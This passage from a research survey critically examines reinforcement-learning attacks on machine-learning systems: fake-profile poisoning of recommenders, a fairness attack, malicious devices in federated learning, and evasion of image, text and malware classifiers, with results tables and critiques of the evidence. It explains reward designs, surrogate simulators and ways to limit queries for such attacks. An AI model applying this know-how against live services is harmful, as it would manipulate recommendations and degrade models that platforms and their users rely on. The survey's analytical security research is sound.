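where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If ψ is 0.2 and the policy used to pick an item with probability 0.10, then a favourable reward gives it no reason to go above 0.12. The clipping doesn't reveal which choice earned the reward. It limits the damage when a late reward credits the wrong one.

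The third technique reduces the number of queries. KGAttack injects three profiles, reads the spy users' lists once, and gives all three profiles the same reward, so a full attack of 75 profiles needs 25 readings. This makes it harder to tell which choices helped, because a single reward covers nearly 50 item choices, and two useless profiles can be rewarded for the effect of a good one. Such errors average out over enough batches, but a full attack has only 25.

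In the algorithm as Chen and colleagues give it, injected profiles stay in the system, so the measurement after the twentieth batch also reflects the first nineteen. Unlike CopyAttack's state, which includes the earlier profiles, KGAttack's state contains only the current one, so the critic cannot separate the new batch's effect from that of the old ones.

### How much the learned policies gained

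Chen and colleagues tested KGAttack mainly on PinSage, a recommender that computes a representation of each user and item from their neighbours in the network linking users to the items they chose. The table gives hit ratios at 20. Last.FM is a dataset of music-listening records.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Random items | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.152 |
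| Target item plus random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target item plus related items | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| KGAttack without the two-level policy | 0.532 | 0.926 | 0.430 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

Both learned attacks beat the simple rules on all three datasets, but the margins varied widely. On MovieLens-1M, KGAttack raised the hit ratio from 0.464 to 0.672. On Book-Crossing, putting the target book in each profile and filling the rest with random related books already achieved a hit ratio of 0.862, and reinforcement learning added only 0.072.

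Without the two-level policy, KGAttack fell to 0.532 on MovieLens-1M, below PoisonRec. The graph was evidently not enough by itself there, and the policy also needed a smaller set of choices. The two-level policy made almost no difference on Book-Crossing, even though it is designed to handle large catalogues and Book-Crossing has by far the largest. Scores there were so close to the maximum that they left little room to show a benefit.

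Chen and colleagues give no error ranges and report no repeated training runs. Nearly all their hit ratios are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that each rests on 500 yes-or-no outcomes. If so, KGAttack's lead over PoisonRec on MovieLens-1M is about twice its standard error, and its lead on Book-Crossing, 0.934 against 0.930, comes to two users in 500. These estimates leave out variation between training runs, which may be large. Chen and colleagues also varied how many links away in the graph the pool could reach. The MovieLens-1M score was 0.648 at one link, 0.672 at two, 0.514 at three and 0.608 at four. The published result is the best of the four, and at three links KGAttack would have scored below PoisonRec. A real attacker would need extra queries to find the best setting, and the budget of 75 profiles doesn't include them.

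The hit ratios also sound more alarming than they are. In both the CopyAttack and KGAttack experiments, the recommender ranked the target item against 100 randomly drawn items, not the whole catalogue. An item in a random position would make the top 20 about a fifth of the time. On Book-Crossing, a book ranked 50,000th in the full catalogue would still make it about four times in five. CopyAttack's hit ratios of 0.26 and 0.27 therefore mean that it lifted obscure films from near the bottom to slightly better than average, which is a real effect but far from getting them recommended to most users.

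This shortcut also made learning easier, because KGAttack's rewards came from the same short rankings, as shown to its spy users. With a real top 20 drawn from thousands of items, many early attempts might have earned no reward.

### Adding ranking position to the reward

*DRLAttack* (Jiaxin Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that depends on an item's position in the list, which a hit ratio ignores. (CopyAttack's first author is Wenqi Fan.) The state is again the list of items chosen so far, and the action is the next item. Before training, the catalogue is cut down to the items most similar to the target and some ordinary ones. Two items count as similar if the same people chose them or gave them similar ratings. An attacker needs other users' data to measure this similarity, even in what the study calls its black-box setting.

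DRLAttack uses Q-learning with a neural network. In the three-item example, the reward moved back one step per attempt. DRLAttack stores past steps and replays them many times, most often those where its estimate was furthest off, so one real attempt can move the reward back many steps without another query. In the default test on a small MovieLens set with 943 users, one reward covered 28 profiles of up to 30 items each, or about 840 choices.

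In the black-box setting, the reward is a sum over 30 spy users:

R = Σ (HR + k − Pos)

Pos is the target item's position in the list, counted from 0, and it equals k if the item is missing. With lists of ten, a spy user contributes 11 if the item comes first, 2 if it comes last and 0 if it is absent. The position term gives finer feedback once the item is on the list, but it doesn't make the reward less sparse, because an item in 11th place and one in 1,000th place both contribute zero. It also changes the goal. One spy user with the item in first place adds more reward than five with it in last place, yet the study's main measure of the attack is hit ratio, which counts users with the item anywhere on their list.

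The ablations provide little evidence that the new reward helps. *DRLAttack* compares the plain hit-ratio reward with one that adds position, using an ordinary network for both. Across three datasets and four numbers of fake users, adding position raised the hit ratio at 10 in four cases, left it equal in one and lowered it in seven. The large gains came when the researchers also switched to a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences. With 1% fake users on the small MovieLens set, the hit ratio then rose from 0.06 to 0.16. They did not test the recurrent network with the plain reward, so it is unknown how much position contributes to the full attack.

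The absolute scores warrant even more caution. On the same dataset with 10% fake users, the black-box attack reached a hit ratio of 0.37, while the white-box version reached only 0.02. Having less information should not make an attacker more effective, so the difference probably comes from the users in the evaluation. The white-box tests used real users, but for the black-box tests the researchers fabricated 100 users to imitate active and inactive customers. They built the spy users to the same two types, so they tested the policy on users much like those that had supplied its reward.

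One result in the black-box tests may be a copying error. The hit ratio on MovieLens-1M rises from 0.08 to 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27 as the number of spy users grows from 20 to 70. The same four numbers appear in another table, where the share of fake users grows from 1% to 10%. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that adding spy users improves the attack.

### An attack on fairness

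The same formulation works for goals other than promotion. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, trained a policy by PPO to widen the gap between the quality of men's and women's recommendations. The state is everything entered so far for all fake users, plus the network of genuine interactions to which it is added. The policy chooses each item and, at the end of each profile, the fake user's gender. Wang and Ge let the policy choose any item in the catalogue that is not already in the profile, and rely on a graph neural network to represent the catalogue.

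The reward is the gap, measured at regular intervals, and zero at every step in between. Wang and Ge measure it on a surrogate retrained on the data entered so far, not on the victim, then test the finished profiles on other recommenders. Their attacker also holds some or all of the training data. They adapted an existing promotion attack to serve as the study's one gradient-based competitor. CopyAttack, KGAttack and DRLAttack include no gradient-based comparison.

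They measured quality by the F1 score, which is higher when a list contains more of the items the user went on to choose and fewer others. The table shows the gap between men and women in hundredths of a point. "Fair" marks victims trained with a penalty for unequal treatment.

| Victim and dataset | Before attack | Best other attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
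| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| NCF, Last.fm | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.71 |
| LightGCN, Last.fm | 2.31 | 1.90 | 2.61 |
| NCF-fair, MovieLens | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| LightGCN-fair, MovieLens | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| NCF-fair, Last.fm | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.96 |
| LightGCN-fair, Last.fm | 0.93 | 0.54 | 2.49 |

The learned attack produced the widest gap in all eight cases, which is decent evidence that a policy trained on one recommender can harm others. But several of the margins are tiny, and Wang and Ge give no error ranges. A competing attack also beat the learned one twice on a different measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

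The gap sometimes widened without women getting worse recommendations. For NCF on MovieLens, women's F1 score stayed at 2.91 while men's rose from 3.00 to 3.14. The clearest harm was to the fairness-trained LightGCN on Last.fm, where women's score fell from 14.09 to 11.57 and men's only from 15.02 to 14.06. In the Last.fm tests, Wang and Ge added 60 fake users with 300 songs each to 587 genuine users, so the attacker controlled about a tenth of the user base.

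The attack increased unfairness in fairness-trained recommenders by an average of 1,260% on the measure weighted towards the top of the list. Two of the four increases in that average were about 60%. The other two, about 2,400% and 2,500%, came from Last.fm, where the gap before the attack was close to zero.

### Feedback at the speed of a real service

All these experiments ran on stored datasets, against recommenders that the researchers had set up themselves. Nobody else was using the system during the attacks, and no operator was watching for fake accounts. Taking the reward from the victim is practical only if a working service returns it fast enough, which these experiments did not test.

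In the CopyAttack and PinSage experiments, the reward was immediate because the researchers trained the victim beforehand and fixed its parameters. New profiles still changed its recommendations, since PinSage computes them from the current network of interactions. Chen and colleagues therefore classify this as evasion. They also attacked two recommenders that retrained on the fake data, and KGAttack beat nearly all the competing attacks on these too. They used small versions of these two recommenders to keep the computation manageable.

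Zhang and colleagues trained their attack, LOKI, on a simulator because the operator of a real recommender decides when to retrain it, and services generally restrict how often anyone gets feedback.

Slow feedback hinders some of these attacks much more than others. At one retraining a day, KGAttack's 25 readings would take less than a month, which a patient attacker might accept. DRLAttack's training schedule includes a step that happens only once every 100 attempts, so a full run presumably takes several hundred attempts, or most of a year at the least. Fan and colleagues state the budget for one attack (30 profiles, and so ten readings) but not how many attacks it took to train the policy. The tree in their Netflix experiment has about 66,000 forks, each with its own small network. Thirty profiles pass through at most 180 of them, so a single attack would leave nearly all the networks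 untrained.

Offline experiments also let an attacker undo failed attempts. In DRLAttack's default test, the share of fake users stays at 3%, so the profiles from each failed attempt must be removed before the next one. On a live service, they would stay in the training data unless the attacker or the operator removed them. Three hundred attempts with 28 profiles each would add 8,400 fake users to a system with 943 real ones.

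Spy users are also easier to obtain in the laboratory than in a real attack. Chen and colleagues drew their 50 spies at random from the dataset's genuine users, so the spies had real histories and were as representative as a sample of that size can be. An attacker would have to create the accounts and give them believable histories beforehand. If the spies' tastes differed from those of real customers, the policy would learn to reach the spies but might not reach the customers.

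*IndirectAD* (2025), a study of poisoning attacks that need fewer resources, notes that 1% of the users on a platform with a million would be 10,000 fake accounts, each of which has to get past the platform's registration checks. It considers it uncertain whether poisoning that requires so many accounts is a realistic threat. KGAttack's 75 fake profiles were 1.3% of the users in MovieLens-1M and 4% of those in Last.FM. An attack on a larger platform may not need the same share, but none of these experiments used a platform large enough to test this.

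## Recommender and federated learning experiments that use a simulator

Rewards from a working recommender are scarce because retraining is slow and queries are limited, and they are hard to interpret because the attacker may not know when the model was last retrained. Suppose he enters one batch of profiles on Monday and another on Thursday, then reads his spy users' lists on Friday. The lists might reflect both batches, only the first, or neither, so he may credit Monday's success to Thursday's batch. For this reason, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles*, call an attack that has to wait for retraining "infeasible in practice" and suggest it mainly as a way for companies to test their own systems.

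The attacker can instead train the policy on a simulator, a surrogate that he runs himself. He can then make as many attempts as his computers allow. But the policy may learn to exploit peculiarities of the simulator that the victim doesn't share.

### LOKI's ensemble of recommenders

LOKI, the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for next-item recommenders, has a simulator made of several recommenders. The attacker trains M different models on the same interaction data and combines their rankings:

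score(i) = −(1/M) Σ wₘ · rankₘ(i)

An item gets a high score if most of the models rank it near the top. Ideally, the attacker adjusts the weights wₘ until the simulator's recommendations resemble the victim's, since a profile that fools one recommender should also fool another that produces similar lists from the same data. Using an ensemble ought to make the policy less dependent on the quirks of any one model, but Zhang and colleagues do not compare it with a single-model simulator.

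In LOKI, the attacker first divides the catalogue into groups. One group contains the target items, another contains everything that the target users have already chosen, and a clustering algorithm forms the rest from items with similar properties. The policy's action is to choose a group, and the program then draws a random item from it. The state is the sequence of groups chosen so far. Like the trees in PoisonRec and CopyAttack, the groups mean that the policy does not have to learn about thousands of items one by one. However, the policy cannot learn that one item in a group works better than another, and the random draw adds noise to the reward. Zhang and colleagues train the policy with a deep Q-network, the neural-network version of Q-learning.

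### An estimate in place of retraining

Even with a simulator, the attacker would have to refit every model in the ensemble to each new profile. LOKI instead estimates the effect of refitting with an influence function, a tool from statistics. Take a model whose parameters minimize its average loss (a measure of its error) on N data points. If the attacker adds one more point z, the model's score f for a target item changes by approximately

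Δf ≈ −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the new point, which gives the direction in which that point pushes the parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss on the existing data rises in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the parameters move a long way where the existing data constrain them loosely and hardly at all where the constraint is tight. Finally, ∇f converts this movement into a change in the target item's score. (The published version leaves out 1/N, which multiplies every reward by the same constant and so doesn't affect which profile is best.)

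LOKI's reward is this estimated change in score, averaged over the target users and items. It avoids both problems in the three-item example. It is seldom zero, because a target item's score can rise while the item is still thousands of places below the top ten, and it arrives after each action instead of after the whole profile is finished. However, a higher score helps the attacker only if it lifts the item onto the list, so the policy learns to maximize something slightly different from the attacker's goal.

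The formula is exact only when the addition to the data is vanishingly small. Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of its data, which consists of 100 numbers averaging 3. If an attacker adds a 5, the formula predicts a new average of 3.020, close to the true value of 3.0198. If the attacker adds 50 fives instead, the formula predicts 4, but the true average is 3.67. The error grows because the formula assumes each added number shifts the average as much as the first.

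In LOKI's main experiment, the fake accounts made up 3% of users and entered 15 interactions each. About 670 accounts therefore added 10,000 interactions to a dataset of 146,000, an increase of 7%. An increase of that size does little harm to the estimate in the one-parameter example. But the average item in this dataset had only 12 genuine interactions. If each fake account chose just one of the 20 target items, each target item would gain about 34. The fake data would then outweigh the genuine data nearly three to one for the parameters that describe the target item. If 34 fives are added to 12 numbers that average 3, the true average becomes 4.5, but the formula predicts 8.7, which is impossible because adding fives cannot raise the average above 5.

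A reward that is much too large can still be useful if it ranks the profiles correctly. Repetition is a more serious problem. If the program always evaluates the formula at the original parameters, two identical profiles receive exactly twice the reward of one, so the reward doesn't show the policy that the second copy adds less. The formula also requires that training has reached a true minimum of the loss and that H is invertible there, and neural networks often meet neither condition. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison between their estimates and real retraining.

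The influence function uses derivatives of the simulator, so LOKI is partly a gradient-based attack. LOKI uses reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of separate items, a step that derivatives don't solve directly.

### What LOKI achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon reviews of beauty products, with 22,363 users and 12,101 products. They attacked two recommenders, BPRMF, which learns each user's general tastes, and FPMC, which also learns which purchases tend to follow which. LOKI raised the display rate more than eightfold on average compared with the better of two heuristics, random items and popular items. With 3% fake accounts, its display rate against FPMC reached 0.055.

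The eightfold improvement is large, but it starts from a very low rate. The experiment had 20 target users and 20 target items, which makes 400 pairs. If the display rate is an average over these pairs, 0.055 means that a target item appeared in 22 cases, and a rate one-eighth as high would mean about three. With counts this small, the ratio could easily have been five or fifteen. The effect is still real, because if the recommender ranked the full catalogue, an item in a random position would reach the top ten less than 0.1% of the time.

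The attack did better against FPMC than against BPRMF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a recommender that learns more complicated patterns gives an attacker more patterns to forge. This is plausible, but two recommenders are too few to establish it. The abstract lists results on two datasets and four recommenders, but the paper reports only one dataset and two recommenders. According to the abstract of *LOKI*, a longer version by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), the attack also beat existing methods on multiple datasets and four recommenders.

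It is also unclear how much the experiment tests transfer. Zhang and colleagues write that they followed a "leave-one-out strategy", which suggests that they removed the victim's model type from the simulator, but their next sentence describes the simulator as an aggregation of all the methods. The attacker can read every user's history, so the simulator learned from the victim's own data. If it also included the victim's model type, one member of the ensemble was almost a copy of the victim, and success against the victim is weak evidence about attacks on an unknown system.

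### News recommenders with a different architecture

In a later study, *Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoid this ambiguity and also check the influence estimate. (This is Xudong Zhang; LOKI's first author is Hengtong Zhang.) They attack news recommenders without fake accounts by replacing single words in the titles of articles that users have already read. The recommender learns from the altered titles when the operator retrains it. The attacker therefore needs a way to edit published articles, which few outsiders have.

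Each edit uses up part of a risk budget, and uses more if the article is popular or the new word differs greatly from the old one. The state consists of the articles as edited so far and the remaining budget. For each action, the policy uses binary trees to choose an article and then a word to replace. The reward is the estimated ranking of the target article after all the edits.

The simulator averaged two neural recommenders, LSTUR and NPA, and the victim models were three others. The table shows mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across users of one divided by the target article's position in the user's list. An article always ranked sixth scores 0.167, and one always ranked third scores 0.333.

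| Attack | DeepFM | NAML | NRMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.152 | 0.163 |
| Random edits | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.176 |
| Heuristic choice of edits | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| Learned policy | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.328 |

The learned policy beat the heuristic on all three victims, by 15% to 30%, so what it learned from the two models in the simulator carried over to different ones. The heuristic still achieved more than half of the total improvement in each case. The researchers trained the policy on 70% of the 500 target articles included in the averages, so the figures may overstate its performance on new targets.

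Xudong Zhang and colleagues report that the influence estimate was 98.7% accurate relative to real retraining, averaged over the three recommenders. They do not define accuracy. If it refers to the ranking score, the error on a score of 0.3 would be about 0.004, which is small compared with the gains in the table. Each estimate took about 1.4 seconds and each retraining nearly a minute. Assuming one reward per episode, computing the rewards for all 2,000 training episodes would take about 47 minutes with the estimate and 32 hours with retraining. The saving would matter far more for a recommender that takes a day to retrain, but nobody has shown that the estimate is as accurate for such a large model.

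### Surrogates built from another service's data

Both of these simulators learned from the victim's own user histories. An attacker who lacks them can build a surrogate from the data of a similar service. Fan and colleagues did this in CopyAttack+, an extension of their attack that copies real profiles from one service to another. They trained a simple recommender on the service from which the profiles came. The surrogate's reward does not replace the victim's in this design but adds to it:

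R = (hit ratio among the victim's spy users) + λ × (hit ratio among all the surrogate's users)

The weight λ sets how much the surrogate counts toward the reward. The surrogate's part of the reward is less noisy because every user in the surrogate can serve as a spy. However, the surrogate has already learned from the profiles that the attacker wants to copy, so entering them again would change little. Fan and colleagues therefore add or remove about 1% of the items in a profile before testing it on the surrogate.

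The extra reward raised the hit ratio at 20 by 5% to 12%. It rose from 0.260 to 0.292 when CopyAttack+ copied Flixster users into MovieLens, from 0.270 to 0.284 with Netflix users, and from 0.293 to 0.329 when it copied Amazon book buyers into Book-Crossing. Training on the surrogate first and the victim afterwards raised it by only 1% to 3%. In both versions the attacker still reads the victim's recommendation lists after every three profiles, so CopyAttack+ does not solve the problem of slow feedback.

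*Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, 2025) relies on the surrogate much more heavily. The policy selects real Netflix profiles and makes small changes to them, such as adding an item or altering a rating. Before training, a clustering step narrows the choice to profiles that resemble those of people who watched the target film. The surrogate is a basic matrix factorization model, which describes each user and film as a short list of numbers, and the reward is the percentage change in its hit ratio. Training took 1.5 million steps, far more than a working service would allow.

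The researchers then attacked two recommenders trained on MovieLens data. Against NeuMF, which adds a neural network to matrix factorization, the attack achieved a hit ratio of about 0.25 with fake profiles equal to 3% of users, compared with 0.095 for linking the target to popular films and 0.02 for random profiles. It also beat both heuristics against BPR, another matrix factorization model. The surrogate did not share NeuMF's training data or exact architecture, so the NeuMF experiment is the most demanding test of transfer among these recommender attacks. However, Agate and colleagues attribute the results to policies "learned solely through surrogate interaction", while their description of the method includes a final phase in which the policy learns from the victim's recommendations. If that phase was part of the experiment, some of the success came from the victim's feedback.

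They also criticize LOKI for its access to the full training data, and they consider it unusable against deep models because working with the Hessian would require too much computation. The news experiment counts against the second objection, since it applied influence estimates to neural recommenders in under two seconds each, but the objection may still hold for much larger models.

### A simulator for federated learning

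In federated learning, many devices train one model together in rounds. The server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device calculates a parameter update from its own data and sends back the update but not the data. The server then combines the updates, adjusts the global model and starts the next round.

Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, consider a group of malicious devices that cooperate to make the global model as inaccurate as possible. The state is the current global model and the set of malicious devices that the server selected for the round. The action is the update that they return. The reward is the resulting change in the global model's loss:

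rₜ = f(θₜ₊₁) − f(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and f for its loss over everyone's data. The rewards over an attack add up to the final loss minus the starting loss, because the losses in between cancel. The attackers care only about the final model, but they receive a reward at each step, so the reward is neither sparse nor delayed. This works like potential-based reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policy is optimal.

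The attackers can't measure this reward on the real system, because it depends on data that stays on other people's devices. They also have only one real training run to attack, and a policy needs many practice runs. Li and colleagues therefore have the attackers build a simulator during the real training. The malicious devices compare successive versions of the global model and reconstruct examples that resemble the data behind the changes. They combine these with their own data to imitate the honest devices. They can copy the server exactly, because Li and colleagues assume the attackers know its learning rate, how many devices it selects and how it combines updates. Li and colleagues call this a white-box attack, although the honest devices' data stays hidden.

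A full update has one number per model parameter, which is too many for a policy to choose directly. For larger networks, the policy instead sets three numbers that control a search for a harmful update. It also observes only the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious devices selected.

### Far-sighted and short-sighted attacks on the global model

Li and colleagues tested the attack mainly on a model that learns to recognize handwritten digits. Of the 100 devices, 20 were malicious, and the server selected ten devices in each of 1,000 rounds. The server also used rules designed to limit the influence of abnormal updates. The competing attacks either followed a fixed rule or did as much damage as possible in the current round, without planning for later ones. Two of them had access to the honest devices' updates, which the learned attack did not.

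The learned attack started in round 100, after the attackers had gathered data for the simulator. Against Krum, a rule that discards updates far from the rest, it quickly reduced the model's accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. A stronger rule limited the size of each update and then took the median for every parameter. Under this rule, the learned attack still reduced accuracy to about 50% on average, and the competing attacks did much less damage.

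Around round 200, the server happened to select five malicious devices at once, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack. It recovered rapidly under the short-sighted attacks but stayed low under the learned policy. With these numbers, the server selects at least five malicious devices about once every 40 rounds, so an attacker who can make the damage last gains a lot by waiting for such rounds. The problem is sequential in the sense used in the control studies, because the attackers cannot predict the server's selection but can respond to it.

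The learned attack also needed fewer malicious devices. It did serious damage with eight out of 100, while the two competing attacks that saw honest updates did no meaningful damage with ten. No attack did significant damage with seven. An attacker may be unable to control even 8% of devices in practice, since that would be 80,000 phones in a network of a million.

These comparisons show that planning ahead helps the attacker, but they don't show that it requires reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Margiotta and colleagues on online learners, a greedy attack that gave the right weight to later harm did better than a learned policy. Li and colleagues did not compare their learned attack with any other far-sighted attack. Their training was also unstable, and results varied widely across five random seeds in two of the settings, although the worst learned attack still beat the best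 result of any competitor.

### The cost of a wrong simulator

In a further test, the attack kept accuracy below 10% when the policy trained with the reconstructed data. Accuracy rose to 20% when the policy trained only on the 200 images that the malicious devices already owned, so a crude simulator worked almost as well as a refined one. However, those images came from the same collection as everyone else's, so they resembled the honest devices' data more closely than attackers could generally expect.

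Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that a wrong simulator does to the attack. Let T be the number of attack rounds, b the share of honest devices and η the server's learning rate. Let δ be an upper limit on the distance between the simulated data and the data on any honest device, where distance means how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one set into the other. The best policy for the simulator then falls short of the truly best policy by at most

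2Tbδ[(L + Lᵥ)L_z η + 2L]

The constants L, L_z and Lᵥ limit how quickly the loss, its gradient and the attackers' future reward can change. The first term in the brackets accounts for errors in predicting the next global model, and the second accounts for errors in estimating its loss. The distance δ counts a slightly inaccurate simulated image as a small error, whereas the measure in the bound on online poisoning counts it as a completely different image. But δ cannot be zero if the devices hold different kinds of data, because the simulator represents them all with a single mixture.

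Li and colleagues simplify the bound to one that grows with the square root of T, reasoning that operators typically set η in proportion to 1/√T. But the 2L term does not contain η, so the bound as printed grows in proportion to T. The simplified version is probably still right, because only the losses of the first and last models count towards the total reward, and errors about the losses in between cancel out.

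The proof assumes that the server takes a plain average of updates from all devices in every round and that the loss has a single, well-behaved minimum. In the experiments, the server selected a tenth of the devices and filtered their updates, and the model was a neural network, so the theorem doesn't cover the attacks that Li and colleagues ran. The only evidence that their simulator was good enough comes from the experiments.

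### How much an attack loses in transfer

A direct way to measure transfer is to run the same fake profiles against both the surrogate and the victim. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* for RevAdv, a gradient-based attack without reinforcement learning. They optimized the profiles on one recommender, WRMF, and then trained other recommenders on the same poisoned data. The attack raised the target items' hit ratio at 10 by 32% on the surrogate, but by only 16% on BPR, 18% on SGL and 22% on LightGCN. It lost about a third to a half of its effect on the other models, even though the attacker had all the genuine data and only the model was different.

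The loss varies by victim. In the same study, the gain for top-20 lists was 21% on the surrogate and 34% on SimGCL, which the attacker had not modelled. The profiles can also be made less specific to the surrogate. Xie and colleagues optimized them against a slightly altered surrogate, chosen because the attack worked worst on it, and the top-20 gain on LightGCN rose from 18% to 54%.

There is little evidence of this kind for the learned attacks. The closest evidence is in an appendix to the news study, which reports that the simulator caused a deviation of 0.003 or less for the learned attack, on scores of about 0.3. That suggests a very small loss when the simulator and victim share their data. None of the recommender studies varies the data and the model separately, so it is unclear which mismatch would hurt an attacker more. The federated experiments do not test a mismatch in the server's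 algorithm, because the attackers know which algorithm the server uses.

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) concerns attacks on a newer kind of target, recommenders built on language models. These recommenders follow hidden instructions from the operator. Because extensive querying is infeasible, the attacker has to reconstruct those instructions as well as the model.

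Victims also change during an attack. The victim in *Learning to Attack* (2026) is a bandit, a program that learns from the response to each choice it makes, so a surrogate of it soon goes out of date. The attacker regularly retrains the surrogate on a window of recent observations. LOKI and the news attack avoided this problem because their simulators and victims learned from the same stored data. On a working service, real users would keep adding to that data after the attacker last observed it and before the next retraining.

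## Experiments on classifiers and recommenders that stay fixed

An attacker whose victim keeps the same parameters throughout has no retraining to wait for or to simulate. Feedback is immediate, and failed attempts leave nothing behind in the model. Unless the model has some built-in randomness, the same input always gets the same output, so a better result means a better input and not a luckier measurement. (KGAttack's main test, on a recommender with fixed parameters, had some of these advantages.)

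If the victim model returns only a label, the only feedback is whether the attack succeeded, and most small changes to the input fail.

Reinforcement learning also has stronger alternatives when the target model stays fixed. An attacker who wants only one altered image can use direct search, so a learned attack is worth training only if it outperforms direct search.

### Early attacks on text, malware and graph classifiers

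*Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants to use someone else's classifier for a different task. Suppose the classifier sorts English questions by type and the attacker wants to sort surnames by origin. The attacker first pairs each origin with one of the classifier's labels, for example Korean with "entity". He then learns a rule that turns each surname into a string of words that the classifier gives the label paired with its origin.

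This rule is the policy, and for each letter and its neighbours it gives a probability for every word in the victim's vocabulary. The state is the surname, the action is the whole string of words, and the reward is +1 if the victim returns the paired label and −1 if it doesn't. The reward isn't sparse, because with five possible origins a random string earns +1 about one time in five.

Neekhara and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on 15 combinations of victim and task. A white-box version, which used the victim's gradients, was more accurate than this black-box attack in all 15. The gap was small in some cases (97% against 95%) and very large in others (95% against 69%). The researchers report that the black-box training needed careful tuning. In three of the 15 cases, the black-box attack was also less accurate than a one-layer network trained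 directly on the attacker's task. Both approaches need labelled examples, so in those cases the attacker would have done better to train the small network.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied the approach to detectors that inspect Windows programs. The reward depended on the detector's verdict. The study reported evasion rates that were "substantial" but depended strongly on the dataset. Rates that vary this much are weak evidence of learning unless random choices evade detection less often on the same files.

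Attacks on graph classifiers came slightly later. These models classify the members of a network, such as the users of a social platform, partly by their links. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 attack by Sun and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to add fake members to the network. If the model later trains on the altered network, the attack is poisoning rather than evasion.

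### Learning from a yes or no

Many attacks on image classifiers take their reward from the victim's confidence scores. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) points out that such attacks don't work against a victim that returns only a label, and it tests a reinforcement learning attacker under both conditions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed an attack for the label-only case. Their reward combines the label with the size of the change, which the attacker can measure himself:

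r = +1/size if the label changes, and −1/size if it does not

Size means the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.04 gets a reward of 25 if it fools the victim and -25 if it fails, while a change of 0.08 gets 12.5 or -12.5. The policy can therefore increase its reward by trying smaller changes after a success and larger ones after a failure. The reward is never zero, but the policy still can't learn from a run of failures which pixels to change. Huang and colleagues suspect that most unsuccessful attacks fail because the policy never finds a first change that fools the victim.

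The basic version of the attack trains a separate policy for each image, using at most 20,000 queries. It succeeds if the label changes while every pixel stays within 0.04 of its original value. The baseline was HopSkipJump, which uses labels to estimate a gradient. Both attacks nearly always succeeded against a small network. Against a larger one, the learned attack succeeded more often than HopSkipJump on three image collections (84% vs. 78%, 84% vs. 80%, and 82% vs. 80%) and less often on the fourth (78% vs. 90%). The comparison covers success within the query limit but not the number of queries each attack used, so it cannot show which was more efficient.

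The same method works on time series, such as electricity readings. It had a higher success rate than two white-box gradient attacks on six of ten datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. That is a surprisingly good result for an attack that is given only labels, but Huang and colleagues removed its query limit for this test.

A second version trains one policy on many images. The trained policy can alter a new image without any queries, but it succeeded only about 50% of the time on one collection and 60% on another. During training, its success rate fell slightly while its changes became smaller, because the reward lets smaller changes make up for a lower success rate. If changes of size s succeed with probability p, the expected reward is (2p − 1)/s, so a 90% success rate gives the same expected reward as a 70% success rate with changes half as large.

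### Image attacks that read scores

Most later image attacks rely on scores returned by the victim model. Their main competitor is Square Attack, a random search that adds coloured squares to the image and keeps those that help the attack.

In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on thousands of images so that it could attack new ones. The state is the current image, its true label and the victim's scores. Each action alters five of the image's 3,072 pixel values and uses one query. The reward is the resulting fall in the logarithm of the victim's confidence in the true label. The program keeps the alteration only if the confidence falls.

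That last rule accounts for much of the attack's success. Even if the alterations were random instead of chosen by the policy, following the rule would be a form of random search. Training raised the success rate by an average of 9% to 13%, depending on the victim model, so most of the attack's success came before the policy had learned anything.

Sarkar and colleagues also train a policy for reuse. At each step, their program tests a slight distortion on every small patch of the image and ranks the patches by their effect on the victim's confidence. The policy then decides how many of the most sensitive patches to distort and how many previously distorted patches to restore. Because the program can undo a bad choice, it doesn't have to plan far ahead.

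Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, instead start learning from scratch for each image. Each attempt alters the whole original image in a single action, so the state never changes and the task is a bandit problem. The policy consists of an average and a spread for each pixel value, and the critic is a very small network that predicts the reward of an alteration. After each query, the program updates the critic 40 times on stored results and the policy 120 times against the critic. The critic is thus a small surrogate for the victim model's behaviour around one image, and most of the learning uses no queries.

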